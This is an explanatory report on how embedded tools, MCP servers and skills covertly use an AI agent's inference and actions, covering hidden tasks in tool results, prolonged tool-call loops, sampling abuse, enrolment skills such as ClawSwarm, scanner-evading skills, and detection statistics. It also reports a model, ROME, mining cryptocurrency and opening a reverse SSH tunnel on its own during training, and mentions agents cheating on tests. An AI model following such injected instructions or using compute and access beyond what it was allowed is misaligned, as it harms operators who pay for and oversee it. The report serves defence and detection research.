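# Detecting covert third-party use of an AI agent's compute and actions

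## What counts as covert third-party use of an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading the result of its last step, deciding on the next one, and calling software tools to carry it out. Much of that software comes from people other than the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and pays for it. Covert third-party use is the use of an agent's computing, permissions or actions for an outsider's purpose without the operator's knowledge or consent. The closest precedent is cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, where the owner pays for the electricity while the machine appears to work as usual. An agent is more useful to an outsider than a computer is, because it can also act in the operator's name.

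### One run of an agent

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages, from reading the request to reflecting on the output, several of which simple agents skip. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to summarise a source file when the operator has connected a tool that writes such summaries.

The agent software first sends the model a request containing the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the programmer's question. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model returns a structured call with the tool's name and arguments because it cannot run anything itself. The operator's software then runs the tool, although the model's provider runs a few built-in ones. Next, the software sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds the model's reply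 and the tool's result. The model either calls another tool or answers the programmer.

A tool's result enters the next model call as text, in the same conversation as the user's words, so whoever writes the result writes part of the model's input.

Each model call also costs money. Providers bill inference, the running of a trained model, mostly by the token, a unit of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word. Tool descriptions, tool calls and tool results all count, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. In autumn 2026 the company's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. With invented but plausible token counts, the programmer's request comes to this:

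| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model call: instructions, tool descriptions and question go in, a tool call comes out | 1,500 | 100 | $0.008 |
| The tool runs and returns a 400-token summary | – | – | none from the model's provider |
| Second model call: all of the above goes in, the answer comes out | 2,000 | 300 | $0.014 |
| Whole run | 3,500 | 400 | $0.022 |

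The operator pays for the first 1,500 tokens twice because the second request repeats them. Providers discount repeated text if the operator turns on caching (on Opus 5.5, cached text costs 5% of the input price), but the table doesn't include this discount. Output costs five times as much as input, so work that makes the model write at length is expensive.

### Embedded tools, MCP servers and skills

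An embedded tool is any third-party code, service or instruction file that the operator has connected to the agent. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The US National Security Agency describes it as the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July.

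Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs the agent is the host, and the programs that offer the agent tools are MCP servers. A server may run on the operator's machine or remotely. One design principle in MCP's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. This limits what a server's author learns, but not what the author can put into the conversation through the tool's results.

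A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start and reads the full instructions when a skill looks relevant to the task. A skill is meant to supply instructions, so its author needs no trick to get them to the model. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct the agent to take unintended actions, and advises operators to audit skills from less trusted sources before using them.

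Anyone can write a tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that third parties often publish these tools with little verification of what they do or where they come from. Yet the tools run largely with the operator's permissions. Zhang and colleagues treat every tool call as a delegation, in which an agent with network access passes that access on to the tool. According to the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an MCP server on the operator's own machine runs with the same privileges as the agent software unless someone confines it. The NSA cites the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, to which users granted blanket access, so its tools could read and write across both private and public repositories.

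Approval can also become outdated because, as the NSA notes, the maker of an approved server can often change what the server does without triggering a new review. In one demonstration involving WhatsApp, researchers built a server that presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

### Three tests

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Direct Access* that the legitimacy of an agent's work depends on whether the source of the task, the owner of the resource, the permitted purpose and the actual beneficiary fit together. For example, a project maintainer may have an agent test official code on an organisation's graphics processor, and an outsider may induce the same agent to train a personal model on it. The operation is the same and the agent has permission for it in both cases, so permissions alone do not settle whether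 the work is legitimate. The paper applies these criteria to six categories of resource, from computing power to official identities.

For embedded tools, covert third-party use is work that an outsider requested, that benefits the outsider, and that nobody disclosed to the operator.

All of the tests require some judgment. Users rarely spell out every step, so "asked for" has to include whatever the request reasonably needs. The benefit test separates exploitation from waste. A badly written tool that returns fifty pages where one would do may cost the operator more than a thief would, but no outsider gains. Disclosure is the hardest to define. A tool's author could openly take payment in the form of inference, and a sentence deep in the terms of service might or might not count as telling the operator. Consent notices for mining in web browsers had already raised this problem. The Model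 Context Protocol specification requires explicit consent before an agent invokes a tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so whether the user is actually asked depends on each application.

Covert use takes two forms. In the first, the outsider uses the agent's inference. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-formatting tool that returns correctly formatted data along with an unrelated reasoning problem for the model. In their notation, the tool returns f(x) + δ instead of f(x), where x is the input, f(x) is the correct output, and δ is the hidden task. The model mistakes δ for the next part of the user's job and solves it, and the operator pays for the inference.

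The second form is steering, in which the outsider changes which actions the agent takes. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that a malicious tool's output can lead a model to call further tools or do things the user never requested. Here the outsider wants the effect of the action, which may use few tokens.

### One tool in four variants

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, built a code-summarising MCP server to test such attacks on a widely used coding assistant. Its experiments, with an honest version added for comparison, show which uses count as covert. The costs below are invented and continue the example run above.

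**Honest.** The tool summarises the file with its own code and returns the summary. The run costs 2.2 cents.

**Using the operator's model, with disclosure.** The tool has no model of its own, so it sends the operator's software a sampling request, an MCP message to run the model on the server's prompt. (The MCP project deprecated this feature in July 2026 but will keep it working for at least a year.) Summarizing a 10,000-character file takes about 2,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens, which costs the operator another 1.8 cents. The tool's author also saves a little by not paying for a model. But the user asked for the work, and the operator knows about it. Not mentioning the extra call would be poor disclosure, but the work still wouldn't serve an outsider's purpose.

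Unit 42 appended a hidden task to the summarising prompt, which made the model write a fictional story as well. The assistant showed the user only the summary, while the story, about 1,000 extra words, appeared in the server's console output. At the prices above, the story cost the user 2.7 cents, which raised the total for the run to 6.7 cents and would add about $267 over ten thousand runs. The same method would work for text that is valuable to an attacker. Unit 42 notes that the story stayed hidden because this particular assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, and that others may show the full text.

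In another experiment, the hidden instruction made the model call a second tool, which wrote the response to a file on the user's machine. The reply mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where few users would notice. The file helped nobody, so the experiment shows only that a hidden instruction can make the model take an action the user didn't request. It would become covert third-party use if the action served the tool's author, for example by adding the author's paid package to the project. A short extra tool call, including the additional pass through the conversation, costs about a cent.

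| Variant | Who asked for the extra work? | Who benefits? | Did anyone tell the operator? | Covert third-party use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | There is none | User | Nothing to tell | No |
| Operator's model, disclosed | User, by implication | User, and the author slightly | Yes | No |
| Hidden task | Author | Author | No | Yes, of inference |
| Added action | Author | Author | No | Yes, by steering |

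### What falls outside

Several other problems produce a similar bill or a similar surprise.

A thief who steals an API key (the password-like code that gives a program access to a model) can call the model directly, without involving the victim's agent. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says this practice, known as LLMjacking, had become a commercial market by early 2026. Guarding the keys does not prevent covert use through the agent, though. Zeng and colleagues found that, across four models, attempts to have an agent use a resource on an attacker's behalf succeeded 62 to 84 percentage points more often than attempts to obtain the resource itself.

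A denial-of-wallet attack is meant to run up the victim's bill, and it succeeds even if the attacker has no use for the output. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of risks for language-model applications, groups these attacks with other kinds of uncontrolled inference.

A provider overcharges when it bills for tokens the run did not use or charges the wrong rate. Overcharging involves no hidden work, and the dispute is about the amount billed.

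An agent can also act against its operator's wishes without an outsider asking it to, for instance by cheating on the tests that are supposed to check its work.

### The vocabulary of detection

An operator looking for covert use has two main kinds of evidence, usage records and traces. A usage record is a stored count of tokens, calls or money, with labels such as the key, project, model and time. A trace is the ordered log of one run, including its prompts, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Attribution means assigning a cost or an action to the user, tool or text that caused it, and it usually requires a trace. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal metadata, so operators may not have the traces they need.

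Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of hijacked runs it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were hijacked, which is what matters to the person investigating them.

Precision depends heavily on how common hijacking is. Suppose that a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that one run in 10,000 is hijacked. Among 100,000 runs there are 10 hijacked ones, of which the detector flags 9. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 innocent runs. Precision is 9 out of 1,009, or just under 1%. In general, if p is the share of runs that are hijacked,

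precision = (true-positive rate × p) / (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of hijacked and innocent runs, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, so a high precision in an experiment means little unless the reader knows the mix of runs. Catching every hijacked run would add only one correct flag to the nine. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one innocent run in 100 to about one in 11,000. At the current rate, the operator reads about 112 flagged traces for every hijacked run found.

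## How can an embedded tool spend the operator's inference?

An embedded tool normally has no access to the operator's model account. To use the operator's inference, its author has to get the agent software to make extra model calls or lengthen existing ones. The author can do this with a sampling request, a prolonged tool call, a task hidden in a tool's result, or a skill that signs the agent up for outside work.

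### Sampling requests

Sampling lets a tool use a language model without having its own. When Microsoft announced support for sampling in its code editor (VS Code, 2025), it explained that servers "can use your existing model subscription" instead of managing their own keys. The operator therefore pays for the tool's model calls even when the tool is legitimate.

The server sends the agent software a prompt and a maximum number of output tokens. It can also send a system prompt and preferences about cost, speed and capability. The agent software picks a model, runs it and returns the output to the server. This makes theft easier, because the tool's author writes the prompt and receives the output directly.

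The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Sampling* (2026), leaves most of the protection to whoever builds the agent software. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse each request, edit the prompt, and read the output before the server gets it. It prescribes no interface for doing so. A token limit is compulsory, but the server proposes it, so a tool's author who wants a longer answer can ask for a higher limit. A server may also define tools for the model to use during sampling and continue the exchange for several rounds. The specification recommends limits on the number of rounds and the rate of requests but does not require them.

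Approval also works only if someone reads the whole prompt. Unit 42 placed its hidden instruction after a genuine request for a code summary, so a user who read only the first lines would have missed it. The user couldn't have spotted it from the reply either, because that particular assistant condensed the tool's output and left out the 1,000-word story.

In Unit 42's second demonstration, the server's prompt kept affecting the assistant after the sampling request ended. The prompt made the model include an instruction in its summary, which became part of the conversation. When the user then asked for improvements to the code and told the assistant not to use any tools, the assistant answered in pirate speak. Anyone investigating only that answer would find no tool call to explain it and would have to go back to the summary to find the cause.

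In the third demonstration, the model wrote a file that nobody had requested. Unit 42's server supplied the file-writing tool, but a common file-system server could have supplied it too. A permission prompt might have alerted the user, although VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns developers not to assume that every tool call produces one.

The evidence available to the operator depends on where the server runs. In Unit 42's example, the user could have found the story in the server's console output. But the author of a remote server controls its console, so the operator would need the agent software's own log of sampling requests and replies.

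The July 2026 revision of the protocol changed how servers send sampling requests. Previously, a server could send one to the agent software over an open connection. Now, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server answers a tool call with a request for more input, and the software repeats the call with the model's output attached. Each sampling request is therefore part of a call that the agent software made, which should make attribution easier for operators who log tool results.

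The same revision deprecated sampling. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few applications supported it, that it was hard to implement properly, and that it was the most security-sensitive of the three features he proposed to drop. Its low adoption limits how many operators this route can reach. Sampling will stay in the protocol at least until the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). Even if it is removed, it will still be available when the software and server agree to use an older version. Van Gent suggested that servers call a model provider directly instead. The tool's author would then pay for the inference, unless the author asks the operator for a key.

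### Tool calls that drag on

A tool's author can also make the agent do a lot of work before it gets an answer. Three studies measured the effect, and each reports a large multiple, but they used different baselines and counted different things, so the multiples can't be used to tell which attack is worst.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified ordinary MCP servers to withhold their answers until the last of a series of calls. Each earlier call returned a notice that the procedure had advanced one step and needed another call, and each call had to include a long list of numbers. If the model abbreviated the list, the server made it repeat the step. After the last step, the server returned the correct answer unchanged, so the user would have seen a slow run with a normal result.

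Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulator on 464 simple requests that each needed one tool. With the modified servers, the models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per request. At the Opus 5.5 price, that output would cost $1.15 to $1.81, compared with 2.2 cents for the whole example run above.

The highest multiple, 658, came from Mistral Large, which wrote 87 tokens with the unmodified server and 57,255 with the modified one. But the multiples depend more on how much a model normally writes than on how much it writes under attack. Across models and test sets, average output varies by a factor of 15 normally but only 1.6 under attack. On the ToolBench test set, Seed-32B wrote the most tokens under attack but had the study's lowest multiple, 65.5, because it normally wrote 1,298 tokens.

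In 76% to 96% of requests, the agents followed the prolonged procedure and still completed the task, compared with a normal success rate of 84% to 100%. Checking the final answer would therefore miss most of these runs. Zhou and colleagues also tried two safety classifiers that read the whole trace, and a prompt that made the model check its own behaviour. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the hijacked runs. The classifiers are designed to detect harmful content, and a list of numbers isn't harmful. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited how much inference the attack could use, but it mostly still worked within them and used up much of the allowance.

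An operator who runs a model on its own hardware loses electricity and computing capacity instead of paying for tokens. In the same experiments, energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and other work on the same machines slowed by about half.

A simulator leaves out much of what a deployed agent can do. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) tested a similar procedure with commercial models in a full installation of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people extend with skills. The skill presented the extra steps as a verification check required by the data provider. Many real services require similar checks, so the agent had no obvious reason to refuse.

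The agent could also run code, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote short scripts to produce the numbers instead of writing them out. At the most demanding setting, the procedure called for 10,000 numbers in total, but no model's output exceeded 5,333 tokens. Running code shifted most of the cost to input, because each extra step made the software send the growing conversation to the model again. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) treats this kind of repeated billing as an attack in itself.

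Across three models and three settings, the skill raised input to between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of a comparable normal request. Gemini had the highest multiple, and its cost rose 14.8-fold, from 1.9 to 28.6 cents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost rose only 5.4-fold, from 18.7 cents to $1.01, but this added three times as much to the bill because its normal request was much larger. The Claude run also failed to return the expected result, which a user would probably notice.

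Dong and colleagues call their cost figures upper bounds because more than 90% of the input at the most demanding setting was repeated text, which providers may discount. If all providers charged 5% of the normal input price for cached text, as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5, Claude's input cost would rise by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 5.1. Gemini's would still rise by a factor of about 16 because its uncached input grew by about the same factor.

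The interface affects how much of this a user sees. In one successful Gemini run, the skill added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. A chat window might show all the calls, while a terminal that displays only short progress messages could hide them. A scheduled run shows the user nothing at the time, but the calls remain in the logs and usage records.

A tool can prolong a run even when its reports are accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a software company that runs an agent for its subscribers and pays for the inference, which makes the company the operator. The attacker is a customer who submits a tool that reports whether a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent a task and asks it to confirm that the process has finished before stopping. As long as new updates keep arriving,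 the tool correctly reports that the process is unfinished, and the agent keeps checking.

The added tool did nothing without the matching prompt. In a test with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made four tool calls for the original task, none to the added tool. With the request for confirmation but no new updates, it made five calls, one of them to the added tool. With continuing updates, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and stopped only because it reached its limit.

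That limit also determined some of the study's multiples. On one business task, calls rose 40-fold, from five to 200, because the limit was 200 rounds. With a limit of 50, the multiple would have been about ten. The study's highest multiple, 93.88, was for Claude Sonnet 5's requests to simulated apps, which rose from 29 to about 2,700. In a separate comparison with runs of the original task, total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.70.

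| Study | Where it ran | Baseline | What it counted | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulator, six models | Same request with the unmodified server | Output tokens | 65.5 to 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | Full OpenClaw installation, three models | Comparable normal request without the added procedure | Input tokens | 2.74 to 16.40 |
| Yu and colleagues | Test tasks with simulated status updates, four main models | Original task without the added tool and prompt | Mostly tool calls | 1.38 to 60 in tool calls, up to 93.88 in app requests |

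The status tool is also hard to catch by inspection. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 versions that Yu and colleagues tested, and the best of four research detectors flagged six. The tool's code matches its description, and each check ends normally. A careless customer could produce the same run by accident, with a badly worded request and a busy directory, so a trace of dozens of identical status checks wouldn't show whether anyone intended them. Changing the tool to check only the first version of the directory it had seen did help. The agent then stopped by itself after a median of 22 calls, even though newer updates were still waiting.

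Some attacks use little of an agent's inference but exhaust its other resources. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, built a testing program called AgentDoS and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. An attacker exploits them through ordinary prompts, without supplying a tool. In one case, the agent kept every file it downloaded, so an attacker could fill its disk by starting repeated sessions. The operator would see a full disk or an unresponsive agent, but the token count could look normal.

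### Hidden tasks and outside services

A hidden task can also arrive in a tool's result, next to the correct answer, as in LeechHijack. The outsider can use the finished work if the agent sends it back, for example in a later tool call.

A skill can instruct the agent to register with an outside service and carry out the jobs it receives there, as in the ClawSwarm case. The operator pays for each job, but the outsider benefits from the work, and the agent may return to the service without another request from the user.

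### Why theft can stay small

The table compares the four routes. In all of them the operator pays for the inference.

| Route | What the tool sends | What the agent or its software does | What the outsider gains | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling request | A prompt for the operator's model | Runs the model and returns the output | Finished text, delivered to the server | The request and reply, if the agent software logs them |
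| Prolonged tool use | Notices or status reports that lead to more calls | Calls the tool repeatedly | Usually nothing except the operator's loss | Many calls to one tool, a longer run and a larger bill |
| Hidden task in a result | The correct answer plus unrelated work | Does the work along with the user's task | The finished work, if it can get out | The task in the tool's result and the extra output |
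| Skill that enrols the agent | Instructions to join an outside service | Registers and carries out jobs | Repeated work | The skill's text and calls to the outside service |

Someone who wants the output has a reason to take little from each operator. Suppose an operator runs the code summariser 10,000 times a month using its own model, at 4 cents a run, for a total of $400. A hidden task the size of Unit 42's story costs 2.7 cents. If the tool's author adds it to one run in twenty, the monthly bill rises by about $13, or 3%, which ordinary growth in use could easily explain. The author gains no more than $13 worth of tokens from that operator, but if 10,000 such operators have installed the tool, the total is worth about $133,000 a month. Taking more from each operator would increase the income for a while, but it would also make somebody more likely to investigate and remove the tool.

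Someone who wants to waste the operator's money has no such reason for restraint, since a small loss achieves little. If one run in a hundred produces 60,000 extra output tokens, as in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the same operator's monthly bill rises by $120, or 30%, even though the attack affects only a fifth as many runs as the hidden task. Each affected run also stands out because it costs about 30 times as much as a normal one.

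An attacker may not follow these incentives. A thief may be greedy or expect to lose access soon, and a saboteur may prefer a slow drain to a sudden one. If the tool charges by the call, its author can also profit from prolonged use, because every unnecessary status check earns a fee. The author would then have the same reason as any other thief to add only a few.

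## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

In several documented cases, outsiders have used other people's agents for their own purposes, mostly to steal data and sometimes to earn commissions or move money. It is much harder to find a real tool that made an operator's model do work for the tool's author, as the data formatter in *LeechHijack* did. Security companies and marketplace scanners found most of the known cases, and they were mainly looking for malware.

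### The Nx packages

JavaScript developers use Nx to build and test large projects. According to Nx's *S1ngularity*, attackers stole the Nx publishing token and used it on August 26, 2025, to release malicious versions of several packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The packages searched developers' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories.

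The attackers used the victims' own agents for part of the search. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* describes how the malicious code called the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and prompted them to list sensitive files. This was covert third-party use, because the attackers requested the work and benefited from it, and nobody told the developers. But nobody had connected Nx to an agent, so it was not an embedded tool. The package ran on the machine first and then started the agent itself. The inference probably cost each victim little, since the attackers were after files rather than inference.

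A timeline by the security company StepSecurity puts the first malicious release at 22:32 UTC. A community member reported the problem in a GitHub issue at 00:30, about two hours later, and npm removed the packages at 02:44.

### ClawSwarm

In April 2026 Manifold, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reported on 30 skills by one author on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Together they had about 9,800 downloads. When agents followed the skills, they registered with an outside server, reported their capabilities and checked in every four hours. In some cases an agent also created a cryptocurrency wallet and handed over the private key, which gives whoever holds it control of the money.

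The agents enrolled and then polled for tasks, which isn't mining, though some coverage called it that. The main skill's instructions, reproduced in ClawKit's *clawswarm*, have the agent read a message channel, look for open tasks and announce that it is online. The agent can also claim tasks that pay in HBAR, a cryptocurrency. An outsider could get inference this way, but enrolment alone doesn't show that any agent completed a task.

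Even an agent that never claims a task costs its operator money, because each check-in runs the model. If a check-in uses 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens (invented but plausible numbers), it costs 4.6 cents at the Opus 5.5 prices, so six a day cost about $8 a month. Another version of the skill, listed on ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* page, recommended a check-in every 30 minutes, which would cost about $66 a month.

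The download total does not reliably show how many agents joined. ClawHub's page for the main skill showed 450 downloads, followed by zeros for "current" and "all-time", which appear to be installation counts. Installation counts may miss manual installations, while scanners and mirror sites can inflate download counts. The author advertised a network of more than 66 agents.

Manifold itself remarked that the project was public. The main skill's listing invited agents to join ClawSwarm, and its text described the registration, the tasks and the recurring check, so the enrolment wasn't covert to an operator who read all this and installed the skill. The description of the same author's cron-helper, however, says it schedules recurring tasks and doesn't mention the network. If it enrols agents in the way Manifold described, an operator who only wanted a scheduler had no reason to expect that.

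According to ClawHub, even the openly described version has the agent regularly fetch a file from the server and "follow the instructions it gives you". An operator can agree to join the network without knowing what instructions the server will send next month, so it is doubtful that the agreement covers all of them. The wallet key is harder to justify, since paying someone requires only the wallet's address. The claim about the key and the download total both rest on the account of Manifold, which has a commercial interest in such findings. The skill's own text confirms the registration and the polling.

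ClawHub's automatic review had marked the main skill as suspicious by April 17, before Manifold published, because of the open-ended instructions from the server. ClawHub issued a warning but did not remove the skill, which was still listed in June. Its page then showed that NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, had reported a command-and-control pattern, meaning that whoever runs the server can direct the agents after installation. The page also showed that all 65 antivirus programs run by VirusTotal, a file-checking service, had found nothing wrong. Both results are reasonable, because the files contained an ordinary registration script and the risk came from instructions that the server had not yet sent.

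Another enrolment skill, on ClawHub's *The Swarm* page, offers agents points and money for helping YouTube channels grow by subscribing and watching videos. The agents' operators can spend the points on promoting their own channels. The listing is open about this exchange, so if the scheme deceives anyone, it is probably YouTube and its advertisers. ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious in April, but by May showed it as having passed its audit.

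### What ClawHub's screening missed

In early 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. Koi traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. ClawHub then added checks by VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious.

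Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that the screening had not blocked and identified five between February and May 2026, as it reports in *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*.

Two of them posed as assistants for users of the charting service TradingView and installed programs that steal data from Macs. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, although both used a fake installation step that had appeared in more than 300 of the earlier skills. Another skill had its malicious command at the start of a file, with 22 MB of filler added because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

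The remaining two skills steered agents for profit. One, money-radar, presented itself as an adviser on foreign banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Each time someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products and followed an instruction to always give the publisher's referral links. The publisher chose the products and could change them without touching the installed skill. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its author's wallet before a new token launched. The author would buy first, at the lowest price, and could later sell to people who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand.

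These cases are the closest in the study to covert third-party use. Like other steering, they needed few extra tokens, so token counts would probably have looked normal. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation. This comparison could expose an undisclosed product feed, but not a disclosed one that serves the publisher.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such threats. The study does not give the number of skills examined, so readers can't calculate what share of them the five represent.

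### How common are malicious skills?

Two larger studies report how many items they examined, so a rate can be calculated. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model for some patterns, and kept 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake keys as bait, and recorded its network connections and file access. This left 762 skills for two reviewers, who confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. One publisher that imitated well-known brands accounted for 85 of the malicious skills.

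Liu and colleagues class 110 of the 157 as "data thieves", which typically download and run outside code and collect credentials. They class 16 as "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions. One of these secretly copied outgoing email to an outside address. Eight more fit both classes, and the rest fit neither.

The study does not report what share of skills used the victim's computing power or promoted a product, and none of the 13 techniques it found in malicious skills covers either. A skill that wasted inference or planted referral links could have been counted under a general heading such as "behavior manipulation", but the sandbox was unlikely to flag it if it stole nothing and contacted only documented addresses. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that they were rare.

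Even for the malware that the study was designed to find, 0.16% is a minimum. The reviewers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and judged that 93% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. If the same share held for all 4,130, the total would be about 4,000 skills, or 4%. But Liu and colleagues also report that most of the 605 skills the sandbox flagged and the reviewers rejected were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with so high a figure.

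Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. They used a small model to select the passages in each skill that drew the most attention as instructions, and a larger model to judge those passages. Two of the three researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, including 82 that looked like ordinary tools. Of those 82, 35 stole credentials and 34 installed malware. Three enrolled the agent with a remote control server or opened a tunnel to one, which is the nearest category to ClawSwarm. The paper again had no category for inference or promotion.

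| Count | Skills checked | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues, three marketplaces | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Etteib and colleagues, ClawHub only | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16% |

ClawHub's drop from 11.9% to 0.16% doesn't measure how well its screening worked. The marketplace had grown tenfold, and Koi's count came almost entirely from one campaign. Etteib and colleagues also set their detector to avoid false alarms and left out 121 flagged skills that the reviewers couldn't agree on.

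Their comparison with other scanners suggests that screening misses many malicious skills. In a sample of 65, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10, while their detector caught 62. The sample favours their detector because it came from skills already flagged in their study. In a laboratory test, the same detector caught only 52% of planted attacks.

The focus on credentials may help explain why hidden inference is hard to find. Some of the skills that Liu and colleagues examined searched for the token that gives access to Claude. A thief with that token can call the model directly, as in LLMjacking, and does not need to hide small tasks in someone else's runs. But the thief's calls may come from an unfamiliar address, and they stop when the owner replaces the key. An embedded tool's calls come from the operator's own software, use the operator's key, and can continue until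 someone removes the tool.

### Mining without an outsider

In one well-documented case, an agent diverted computing power without being asked to by an outsider. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained a model called ROME by having it practise tasks with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

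The team first took this for an ordinary break-in or a configuration error, but the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and that the model had started these actions itself. Without being prompted to do either, it had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets someone outside reach a machine even if the firewall blocks incoming traffic.

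This case is a useful example of detection, although it falls outside covert third-party use. The firewall revealed the problem, and only the training logs showed which episodes had caused it. *Let It Flow* does not report how long the mining lasted, so the delay before the first alert is unknown.

Tool-call records alone might not have been enough. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a check that compares the destinations in those records with a list of allowed hosts. This check could have caught the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination, but not if it had done so inside a shell command. It would also have missed the use of the graphics processors unless the agent used them through a recorded tool call. Network monitoring can miss a hidden task if the agent returns the task's output to the same tool, because the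 agent need not contact a new address.

### What nobody has counted

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages | A community member | Malicious packages, reported in a GitHub issue | About two hours |
| ClawSwarm | ClawHub's scanner, then Manifold | For the scanner, instructions to obey a remote server | Unknown |
| Skills missed by ClawHub's screening | Unit 42, and JFrog for one | Contents of the skills and the sites they contacted | Two weeks at most for the Mac malware, otherwise unknown |
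| 157 malicious skills | Liu and colleagues | Suspicious patterns, then behaviour in a sandbox | Up to three months |
| Alibaba's training run | A firewall, then the training team | Network traffic, matched with logs | Unknown |

The first warning did not come from a bill or a token count in any of these accounts. Such signals may be weak, or few people may have been watching them. There is also a selection effect, because an operator who notices only an odd bill may never trace it to a tool and so have no case to publish.

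No study appears to have measured hidden inference use as a share of a known total. Counting skills in a marketplace would not be enough, since a skill that nobody installs counts as much as a popular one. An operator would want to know the share of runs or spending affected. Researchers could start by running a random sample of tools with a working model and reading the traces for work the user had not requested.

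Finding nothing would be informative if the sample were large enough. If n randomly chosen tools contain no hidden task, the true share of tools with one is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tools would put it below 0.1%. This assumes that the test would expose any hidden task, and that takes many runs per tool. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate three to five times. A tool that adds its task to one run in twenty would behave normally in all five runs 77% of the time (0.95⁵). It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the task at least once, or 177,000 runs for 3,000 tools. At 2.2 cents a run, as in the honest code summary, running the model would cost about $3,900, and checking the traces would probably cost far more.

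## How common was cryptojacking, and why did the counts differ?

Nobody appears to have counted hidden inference, but several teams have counted cryptojacking, the best-measured case of covert computing on other people's machines. Most of them started from the same ranking of popular websites within a few months of each other in 2018, yet their estimates of the share of sites with cryptojacking ranged from under 0.1% to 0.5%.

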